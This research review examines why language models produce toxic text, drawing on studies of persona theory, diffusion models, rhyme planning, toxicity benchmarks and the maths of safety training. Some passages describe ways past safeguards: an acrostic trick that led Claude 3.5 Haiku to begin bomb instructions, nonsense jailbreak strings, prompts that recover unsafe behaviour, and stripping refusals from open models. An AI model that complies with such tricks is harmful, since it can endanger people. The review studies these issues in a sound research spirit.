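Accurate prediction gives no reason to favor a coin landing on the nicer task. The Assistant's traits can't directly explain the result either, because the model was completing the user's message, not its own reply. Post-training had evidently changed the model's probabilities in a setting far from the conversations it was trained on. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that a finished chatbot is not purely predictive, although they add that the Assistant's traits may simply have carried over into other text the model writes.

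Features are directions in a model's internal activity that represent something, such as a topic or a tone. Most features of a chatbot already exist in its base model. One study found that under 1% were specific to the post-trained version. Across such studies, the new features often relate to refusals or the layout of a conversation. So post-training seems to add something new, but nobody yet knows how much it matters.

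A weakness of the persona account is that it can accommodate most findings that seem to contradict it. When a chatbot states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the underlying model's limited ability. When a string of nonsense makes a chatbot obey a harmful request, they call this something like a bug. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, expresses confidence that the account captures an important part of how chatbots behave. It leaves open whether post-training also gives them goals "beyond plausible text generation", and whether the account will still hold as post-training grows.

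### Models that fill in the blanks

Some language models, called diffusion language models, don't predict the next word. A diffusion model starts its reply with a row of blanks. At each step it computes probabilities for every blank at once, the software fills in some of them, and the model recalculates the probabilities for the rest. Developers train it by hiding tokens in ordinary text and having it restore them, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. Such models should have the same problem with toxic output if it comes from imitating human text, but should largely avoid producing it if it comes from writing words in order.

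The parrot argument implies that language models imitate text. Bender and colleagues define a language model as any system trained to predict a piece of text from the text before or around it, a definition that also covers diffusion models.

The most direct evidence concerns stereotypes. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) prompted two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, for stories about people in 60 occupations. Before either model filled in any blanks, they measured the probability it gave to a female main character. These probabilities tracked the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Dream is the weaker test because its developers started from an existing next-token model, but LLaDA learned the association from scratch by filling in blanks.

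The order of writing did matter, because it strengthened stereotypes that LLaDA had learned from its training text. LLaDA's standard software draws a token for every blank and keeps those to which the model gave the highest probability, so it tends to discard a less likely choice, such as "she" where "he" is more probable, and draw again. Che and colleagues calculate that the effect they measured would make an option with a 40% chance appear 22% of the time. The software also tends to write context that suggests a man before it reaches the first pronoun. For stories about a manager, LLaDA gave 66% of its probability to a woman, but only 21% of the finished stories had one.

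The same software favours whatever reply is already most likely. In most conversations that is a civil one, so the software would not necessarily make abuse more common, but in a hateful thread it could. This is only a guess based on how the software works, since Che and colleagues did not measure toxicity.

Direct evidence on toxicity is limited. *TESS 2* (2025) considered it likely that its diffusion model shared the toxicity problems of next-token models, but did not test this and called it an open question. *d2* (2025) took a small model of a related type, trained on web text, and rewarded it for toxic output until it scored close to the maximum on a toxicity classifier. This shows that such a model can write abuse when trained to, but does not show how often it would do so otherwise.

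Better figures exist for harmful requests, which are a different problem from toxic language. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put plainly worded harmful requests to four diffusion chatbots and used another AI model as judge. Each chatbot gave harmful answers at most 3% of the time. The team also tried six orders of filling in the blanks, including left to right, right to left and random, and the average rate was at most 2% for each order. These results are for replies of moderate length, and the rate rose to about 14% for the longest replies tested. Evidently developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests even if it doesn't write from left to right.

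A proper test of whether toxicity comes from writing words in order or from imitating text would train a next-token model and a diffusion model on the same web text, then score their output for toxicity. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, came close by training one of each on the same 50 million tokens with nearly the same amount of computing. But the text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with little abuse, and the study compared training speed and variety. The next-token model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, while the diffusion model's openings were far more varied. Apparently nobody has yet published an equivalent comparison for toxicity. For now, the results on stereotypes are the best reason to think that the problem lies in the text these models imitate.

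## What does a model work out before it chooses the next word?

A program that writes one token at a time could choose each token without preparing for later ones. Rhyming verse is a convenient way to test whether language models work like this. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that makes sense and rhymes with the first line, so a writer who starts looking for that word only when the line is nearly finished will often get stuck.

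### The rhyming experiment

Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot the company released in 2024, writes rhyming verse. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write most of the line with little regard for the ending, then look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

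In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The software chose the most probable token at each step, and the resulting second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how the model arrived at "rabbit", researchers trained a second network to approximate its computations using 30 million features. They can often label such a feature from the texts in which it is active. They then worked backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that had made the word more probable. An important group was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words with that sound, including "rabbit" and "habit".

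The second network is an imperfect copy, so this was only a hypothesis about the chatbot. The team tested it by changing the activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the ending, because the comparison that led up to the starving rabbit would not fit "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change at other tokens did not affect the ending. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes another variation, in which the team suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound and the model ended the line with "jaguar", which fits the meaning but does not rhyme.

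The team then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended in that word. Some of the results are strained, such as a verse about a bot called Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One published line written with the "rabbit" feature added ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent something of the animal as well as the word.

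The 70% measures how reliably the model writes towards a planted ending, not how often it picks an ending in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also warn that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

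### A simpler test on 23 models

Anthropic keeps the weights of its models private, so outsiders can't repeat the rhyming study. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a simpler test in *What's the plan?* and ran it on 23 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

They collected lines of verse ending in each of ten rhyming sounds. For each model, they averaged its internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", then subtracted the second average from the first. They then took a new line that rhymes with "sick", added one and a half times this difference to the model's activity at a single token near the line's end, and let the model write the second line. In most models, the second line then rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model's second lines normally rhymed with the first.

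Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan a rhyme in advance or only store the sound of the first line and look it up at the last word of the second. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the missing word. In "And stood for years, enduring every", nothing indicates that the line belongs to a couplet. Yet every model supplied words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have led up to the rhyme.

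When the team pushed a model towards a different rhyme, the middle of the line changed to lead up to it. For example, after a first line ending in "reddish brick", one model's preferred ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

The models also worked out answers to questions in advance. An answer such as "an eye" or "a heart" needs the right article, which comes before the noun. Maar and colleagues changed the models' internal activity at the end of a question to replace an answer beginning with a vowel with one beginning with a consonant. In all 23 models, "a" became more common and "an" less common. This is only a word or so of look-ahead, but it shows that the effect is not limited to verse.

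Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, and post-trained versions scored higher than base models. Base models plan too, so next-token prediction must be enough to produce some planning, and post-training probably strengthens it. Maar and colleagues use "planning" narrowly, to mean that the model represents a later word at an earlier position and uses that representation to choose the words in between. They did not test whether models plan a whole argument or intend to insult somebody.

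### Why next-token training rewards preparation

The token after the line break in the carrot couplet was "His". Knowing that the line will end in "rabbit" hardly helps predict "His", so it is puzzling that next-token training teaches a model to work out the ending so early. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains this by following the training signal through the network. The paper identifies three ways training can teach the network to compute something at a given position.

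In direct learning, the computation helps to predict the very next token.

In pre-caching, the network's computation at one token helps it predict a later one. When the network processes a token, it can use the lists of numbers it computed for all the earlier ones. If computation at a line break lowers the loss on "rabbit" at the end of the next line, training strengthens that computation, because the total loss is the sum of the losses at every position in the text.

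Circuit sharing happens because the network applies the same weights at every position. When it learns a computation that is useful at some positions, it tends to perform that computation at others too, whether or not it is useful there.

To measure how much pre-caching matters, the team trained small models on simple children's stories and blocked the training signal from later losses to earlier positions. The average loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability of the true next token fell from about 8% to under 4%. The models trained this way still learned parts of speech and other simple grammar about as well as ordinary models. Preparing for later tokens evidently matters a good deal for telling a story, but not for basic syntax.

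In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to represent the board, which the lists never show. It was most accurate about squares that affect which moves are legal next, but it also tracked other squares, less reliably, even though they don't help predict the next move. By the team's measurements, it learned those squares through pre-caching and circuit sharing.

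Another reason a model works out the rhyme early is probably that the people who wrote the couplets in its training data usually had a rhyme in mind before they finished the line. Guessing the rhyme therefore helps the model predict the middle of the line as well as the end.

Rofin and colleagues nevertheless doubt that planning explains look-ahead in general. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they estimated how strongly each feature affects later predictions compared with the next one. They also measured how much each feature helps when using the model's internal activity to guess tokens several places ahead. If look-ahead came from planning, the same features should score high on both measures, but the correlation was negative. They conclude that information about later tokens is a by-product of predicting the next one. For example, a feature that marks a text as a recipe would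 help predict the next token and also narrow down the fifth.

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Their conclusion conflicts with that of Rofin and colleagues more than the results do. Rofin and colleagues looked for a general tendency among thousands of features on ordinary text. The rhyming studies chose passages in which a distant word is tightly constrained, changed the model's activity, and found that the words leading up to the distant word changed. This is stronger evidence, but it only covers passages of that kind. Most look-ahead in everyday prose could therefore be a by-product, even if models prepare their rhymes in advance. Computer code may be another exception, since Rofin and colleagues found that features with an unusually strong effect on later tokens were often related to code.

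### A theorem about longer passages

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain conditions, a model that gets each token about right cannot produce passages that no person would write.

A checker is a program that reads a prompt and the next k tokens and answers yes or no to some question, such as whether the brackets match or the sum is right. According to the theorem, if a network of suitable size has the lowest next-token loss possible for that size, no checker below a given complexity can tell its passages from real ones. Averaged over prompts from the training text, each such checker will answer yes about as often for the network's continuations as for the originals. The size of network needed depends on k and on the complexity of the checker, but not on the length of the documents.

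The proof turns any successful checker into a way of improving the model. Suppose a checker answers yes to the model's passages more often than to real ones, and the difference between the two rates is a. Making passages of that kind somewhat less probable would then lower the average loss per token by at least

a² / 4k

If the difference is 0.2 and the passages are 10 tokens long, the loss falls by at least 0.001. The improved model must be slightly larger, because it contains the checker. So Cao and Vempala compare a network with a slightly larger one, and stop when the extra size no longer lowers the loss by the required amount. At that point no such checker can exist. Nobody needs to know what the checkers are, because lowering the loss in this way rules them all out at once.

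The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The proof is for recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry forward a limited working memory. Most chatbots instead use transformers, which can look back at every earlier token. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, but real training only gets near it. The network's size stays moderate, but the bound on its computing time grows exponentially with k. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what the next-token loss rewards than as a guarantee about any chatbot.

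The argument that a good predictor will produce matching brackets also implies that it will produce abuse about as often as people do. This holds for whole passages as well as for single tokens, because a simple toxicity classifier is one of these checkers.

### Where next-token training falls short

Cao and Vempala give an example of a sentence that is hard to write from left to right. Anyone can produce a true sentence about the prime factors of a huge number by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a model that has to continue "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" gets the number first and must factor it. Mathematicians generally assume that no efficient method exists for factoring large enough numbers.

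Other failures have come from models' tendency to predict likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained on prediction should do best when the right answer is a likely string of words. They tested this with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Every message has one correct decoding, so it should not matter how common its wording is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was apparently partly decoding and partly guessing what someone would have been likely to write.

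Those figures are now out of date. In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before answering. It did much better than earlier models. Written working lets a model decode a message letter by letter, so it relies less on guessing. But o1 still did better when the answer was probable, and it tended to use more tokens to reach improbable answers.

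Next-token training can also fail to teach a model to look ahead, as Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed with a puzzle in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). The prompt describes several roads leading out of a central town and names a destination at the end of one of them. The model has to list the towns along that road. Only the first choice is hard, and working back from the destination makes it easy.

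During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier towns before it predicts each later one, so it can get nearly every town right by looking up which one comes next on the map. It learns this shortcut instead of learning to choose the road, and when it has to write the whole list itself, it picks a road at random. Pre-caching doesn't help because the later towns are already easy to predict from the text, so working out the route in advance would not lower the loss on them.

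Some models learned to solve the puzzle when the researchers trained them to produce the whole list without seeing its earlier towns. In 2025 Nagarajan and other colleagues extended the work to small open-ended tasks, such as finding new connections between items. Training on several tokens at once produced more answers that were both valid and original. Rofin and colleagues summarise this research as showing that next-token training can lead to shortcuts or a lack of creativity, and that multi-token training reduces these problems. The tasks are artificial, and real text rarely reveals the answer so clearly, but they show that a model can predict nearly every token correctly and still choose wrongly at the one step that matters.

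### What better prediction has bought

Despite these gaps, models have become more capable as their loss has fallen. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The typical probability that a model gave to the true next token therefore grew by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

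Pachocki links this fall to OpenAI's recent results in mathematics. In October 2026 the company released work on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs in the first few days. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Most were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

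Some of a model's ability comes from training other than next-word prediction. Pretraining loss describes the base model, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

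In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with public weights whose base versions predict text equally well, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of public-weight reasoning models. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

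The sudden acceleration in 2026 is also open to some doubt. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes loss per token hard to compare, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the drop but thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Kaplan has published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls, so none of this casts much doubt on the general direction.

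### Recall, understanding and control

Recall alone cannot explain everything language models do, because they have solved open mathematical problems whose solutions were not in any training text.

A language model can work out an intermediate fact before it chooses the next word, even in a simple task. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active along the way. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which would not have happened if the model had only memorised the sentence. They also found a shortcut that linked Dallas directly to Austin without going through Texas, so recall and reasoning can contribute to the same answer.

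In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model does arithmetic to predict ordinary text. A citation in the training data might give volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and then the year, 1995. To predict the year, the model in effect adds the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. The researchers found that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which the model also uses for plain sums, was active at that point. When they swapped it for a feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. These measurements are evidence against the conclusion that a model trained to predict words can only look them up, which already rested on the redescription fallacy.

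None of this settles whether a model understands what it writes, since better performance cannot answer Bender and colleagues' argument about intentions.

We also can't learn much from these results about whether developers have toxic patterns under control. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so the figure doesn't directly measure abuse. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If lower loss means better prediction of human writing in general, a base model with lower loss should also be better at continuing a hateful thread in the same spirit.

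A model's internal activity also does not always govern what it writes. Anthropic describes a trick in which a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and act on the result. The model spelled out "BOMB" and began to give instructions. Anthropic's researchers found that it had detected that the request was dangerous well before it refused. Features that favour grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and the model refused only when it could start a new one.

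## How does toxic text in the training data become toxic output?

Pretraining teaches a model abusive wording and the situations in which people use it, because learning both lowers the loss. Suppose that 1% of the training text comes from hostile arguments, and that an insult comes next 30% of the time in those arguments and 0.1% of the time in all other text. Overall, an insult comes next about 0.4% of the time. A model that always gave insults this overall probability would have a loss of about 5.5 whenever an insult appeared in an argument. A model that recognises arguments and raises the probability to 0.3 has a loss of only 1.2. Training therefore rewards the model for detecting signs of a hostile argument, such as earlier insults, the layout of a forum or the topic.

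A model trained on data that includes toxic text will rarely insult anyone when continuing a recipe but will often do so when continuing a quarrel. A base model that continues abuse with more abuse is predicting well, although researchers call the tendency to produce toxic text from a prompt "toxic degeneration", which suggests a malfunction.

### The founding study

Most research on toxic degeneration builds on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a 2020 study that had models complete 100,000 sentence openings and scored the results for toxicity with Perspective API. Samuel Gehman's team tested only base models: OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and CTRL, which starts each text with a label for the kind of source it should imitate.

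The team first gave the models only the marker or label that starts a text, with no opening words, and collected 10,000 snippets of up to 20 tokens from each. On average, the most toxic of 100 snippets scored above 0.5 for every model, and the most toxic of 1,000 scored above 0.9 for most models. The team then added openings. In 25 attempts per opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 47% of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. The other models' results were similar.

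About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open recreation of that dataset, the share was 2.1%. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

GPT-1 was trained on novels instead, and 9.1% of a sample of sentences from them counted as toxic. Without a prompt, it reached high toxicity scores sooner than the other models. This fits the idea that models get their toxicity from their training data, but the novels were scored by sentence and the other data by whole document, and the models differ in more than their data.

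CTRL offers better evidence about context because the team ran the same model with two different labels, each a single token. With no opening, the Wikipedia label led to much milder text than the label for general web text. With a toxic opening, the label made little difference. CTRL produced at least one toxic continuation for 81% of these openings with the Wikipedia label and 85% with the web label.

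### Worst cases and averages

The figures for 25 attempts are worst-case rates, and they can be high even when toxic replies are rare. If each reply has probability p of being toxic, it has probability 1 − p of being harmless. The probability that at least one of n independent replies is toxic is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Given no opening text, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic snippet in 33% of sets of 25. If the snippets are independent, each has about a 1.6% chance of being toxic. The table shows how quickly such small risks add up.

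| Chance that one reply is toxic | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 | At least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.6% | 33% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 4.2% | 66% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The average rate describes what one user can expect from one reply. A company whose chatbot writes millions of replies also needs to think about the worst case.

In practice, some prompts are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula that gives each prompt its own probability, and finds that much of the risk often comes from a few prompts. Without more information, we therefore can't convert the overall rate of toxic replies into the worst-case rate, or the reverse. For example, two models could each give toxic replies 1% of the time. If the first has a 1% risk on every prompt, its worst-case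 rate, the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts, is 22%. If the second always gives a toxic reply to one prompt in a hundred and never to the rest, its worst-case rate is 1%.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 replication, sampled one GPT-2 continuation per opening and found that 4.2% overall scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Most scores were close to zero, with a long tail of higher ones. If every opening carried the same 4.2% risk, 66% of openings would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, well above the 47% that the original study found for harmless openings. The gap could exist because the risk is concentrated in certain openings, but the studies also used different selections of openings, and Jigsaw retrained the classifier between them.

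### Recited text and learned style

A model can produce an abusive sentence by reciting one from its training text or by composing a new one in the same style. Researchers test for recitation by giving a base model the start of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorised passages from 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. Even so small a probability is evidence of memorisation, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, and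 models rarely assign such high probabilities throughout a passage they have not memorised.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly the whole book. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had already found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models recite more of their training data when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in that data, and when the prompt is longer. Developers can reduce recitation by removing duplicate texts before training, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

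Some toxic output probably consists of short phrases the model has memorized, because common insults and slogans appear many times in the training data. Gehman's team found 1,225 openings that led every base model it tested to produce at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, but some of the harmless ones stopped partway through a stock phrase, for example after "full of", or just after an opening quotation mark.

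However, recitation doesn't explain the general pattern that toxic openings made toxic continuations much more common. In the original sentences, which the team had cut in two, a more toxic first half went with a very slightly less toxic second half (a correlation of −0.08). A model that recited the originals would have reproduced this relationship. The models had evidently learned from all their training text that abuse tends to follow abuse, and they applied this to sentences whose real endings were often milder.

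Removing duplicates from the training data or blocking exact copies works against recited passages, but a style learned from millions of pages has no single source to delete.

### Larger models and post-trained models

A very small model may not learn abuse properly if it is rare in the training data. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Virginia and the Allen Institute for AI, examined this as part of a larger project in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. They collected 425,000 openings in 17 languages, averaging about 400 tokens instead of 13, and tested 62 models on a selection of them. They mainly report the average toxicity score over ten continuations per opening, so their figures are not worst cases.

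Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) isolated the effect of size by using Pythia, a family of base models that share the same training data and differ in size. On English openings, toxicity rose with model size from 70 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the smallest model, to around 2.8 billion, where it levelled off. Ai2's summary suggests that larger models learn more of the toxicity in their data, but "only up until a certain point".

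One would expect this levelling off, because a good predictor produces abuse only about as often as people do in the same context. Once a model approaches that rate, further growth should make it better at predicting when abuse is likely, without making it produce more abuse overall. Size also matters less than other differences between models. Across the study's base models, which came from different developers, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015.

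Post-training had a larger effect. Base models averaged 0.281, and models trained on instructions or preferences scored clearly lower. At the extremes, one Pythia model scored 0.328 and a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.078. Training on preferences brought almost no improvement over training on instructions. The choice of algorithm also didn't make much difference when Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same preferences.

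Post-training also weakened the link between how toxic the opening was and how toxic the model's continuation was. The correlation between the two was 0.65 in base models, 0.44 in models trained on instructions, and 0.49 in models trained on preferences. Among highly toxic openings, the correlation for the preference-trained models was only 0.16.

The benefit varied across languages. Three families of post-trained multilingual models generally produced more toxic text in languages with less training data, and their output was especially toxic in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained too little Hindi and that the models received no safety training in it.

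### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Web data still contains about as much toxic text as it did in 2020. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify three million pages from three widely used web datasets. GPT-4o classed 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, which are filtered. The paper's definition of toxic text is much wider than rude language and includes pornography, drug sales, disinformation and the promotion of self-harm. Hate and violence made up only 0.2% to 0.3% of pages.

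That small share is still a lot of text. If 0.2% of a trillion training tokens were hateful, a model would be trained on two billion hateful tokens, about as much text as 15,000 novels.

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft then had six base models continue about 10,000 passages from such pages, always choosing the most probable token. The result was toxic about 10% of the time when the opening was safe and 76% of the time when it was toxic. For hate and violence alone, the figures were 1% and 65%. The figures for toxic openings are probably too high as a measure of what the models added, because the team judged the opening and continuation together. They also cut each passage at the point most likely to lead to something toxic, so ordinary safe openings would probably lead to toxic results less than 10% of the time.

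Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They report a "toxicity probability" of 99% on toxic prompts and 20% on harmless ones for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 63% and 3% for the version trained to follow instructions. This measure is probably the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic reply. They describe it as an average score, but an average can't be higher than the expected maximum, which they give as 0.84 for this model. The comparison between versions is still informative.

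Zhang and colleagues also looked for the words and sentence structures that trigger toxic output. They took prompts that had led to highly toxic replies and used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word had contributed. Nouns made up 25% of the influential words, more than any other part of speech, and they often named a minority group or were vulgar. About a third of the influential words were the grammatical core of a clause, usually its main verb. They conclude that short, direct statements and commands aimed at a specific target are especially likely to trigger toxic replies.

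This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Nouns are common in any English text, and every complete sentence has a grammatical core. Showing that these features matter would require comparing how often they appear in these prompts and in prompts that led to harmless replies or, better still, rewriting the prompts to see whether the replies changed. In a more revealing example from the study, a vulgar prompt broke off after "you entitled", and the model completed the insult before saying it couldn't engage with that kind of language. Completing the phrase apparently took priority over declining, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku finished its sentence about bombs before it refused.

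How toxic a post-trained model appears depends heavily on the measure. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four small post-trained models on ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about minority groups designed to elicit subtle hate speech. Each model's worst reply scored between 94% and 97% for toxicity, which makes the models look almost identical and very dangerous. Between 34% and 40% of replies counted as toxic, which is still high, but the prompts were meant as a stress test. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 of the toxic openings from 2020 and found an average toxicity score of 17.7% for ordinary instruction-trained models and 41.9% for versions that developers had fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Later training can therefore undo some of the improvement, even when its purpose is unrelated to toxicity.

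All these figures come from models with public weights, many of them small. They are only weak evidence about the leading commercial chatbots, which usually have filters around them.

### How far does "toxic text in, toxic text out" go?

The claim that language models merely predict the next word describes base models fairly well, especially when the prompt is already toxic, but it is less helpful in explaining why most of their output is harmless. Most of the training text is harmless too, and a model that has learned when people are abusive will produce abuse mainly in similar contexts. Even when given openings from web text, GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation only about one time in 25.

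The slogan also can't explain why the same model behaves so differently from one prompt to the next. CTRL's training data stayed the same when the team swapped its label, as did Grok's when xAI changed its instructions. The slogan doesn't account for post-training either. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B had the same pretraining, but one produced far less toxic output than the other.

A model can learn about hatred from text that isn't hateful. Mendu and colleagues found that pages discussing hate and violence neutrally, such as news reports and history lessons, were between 6 and 12 times as common as pages promoting them, depending on the dataset. A model could therefore learn an antisemitic meme from articles that explain and condemn it, then use the meme when the context calls for an antisemite's reply.

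## Do toxic patterns return when safety training is removed?

A language model learns how people write abuse before post-training makes it much less likely to write any itself. Many people infer that the tendency to write abuse remains and will return if the safety training is removed, which is true in an idealised mathematical version of safety training. In real models, whether bad behaviour returns depends on how the model lost its safety training and on what kind of behaviour we look for.

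### The idealised case

When developers train a model on rewards, they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For any given prompt, training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Both averages are over replies that the current model writes. The old and new probabilities are those that the starting model and the current model, respectively, assign to a reply. The second average is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model moves away from the starting model. β sets the size of the penalty.

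We can work out the best possible result exactly. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot help, so the reward minus β × ln(new ÷ old) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging this gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward for the reply, and ∝ means that we then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives a toxic reply 2% of the time, the toxic reply's reward is 5 points lower than the safe reply's, and β is 1. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, the toxic reply's weight falls from 0.02 to 0.000135, while the safe reply's stays at 0.98. Rescaled so the weights sum to 1, the toxic reply's probability is about 0.014%, so toxic replies in a million conversations would fall from 20,000 to about 140. If the reward is then removed, so that every reply scores the same, the exponential is the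 same for every reply, the best result is the starting model itself, and the toxic rate returns to 2%.

According to the formula, no finite reward can reduce a reply's probability to zero. The result also depends heavily on the prompt. The same reward would cut the starting model's rate of toxic replies from 30% to 0.29% on a hateful thread, but only from 99% to 40% on a prompt that almost always makes it toxic. Somebody who finds such a prompt can therefore get much of the old behaviour without changing the weights.

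Real training differs from this ideal in several ways. Most importantly, the reward's effects are stored in the weights, so the reward doesn't have to continue after training ends. The 2% would return only if somebody kept training the model with the penalty but without the reward. People who fine-tune a finished chatbot for another purpose normally use neither, so nothing in their training pulls the model back to where it started.

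The starting model in the formula is also usually not the base model. Developers tend to apply rewards to a model they have already trained on example conversations, so even a perfect reversal would only recover that model. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on some changes its replies to others. Finally, real training stops before reaching the optimum, the rewards come from imperfect judges, and some developers leave out the penalty.

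### Three kinds of removal and two kinds of harm

A model can lack safety training for three reasons. A base model never had any. A chatbot can lose some of its safety training when a later developer fine-tunes it on harmless material, for example to improve its German. And people can deliberately strip refusals from any open model, meaning one whose weights they can download.

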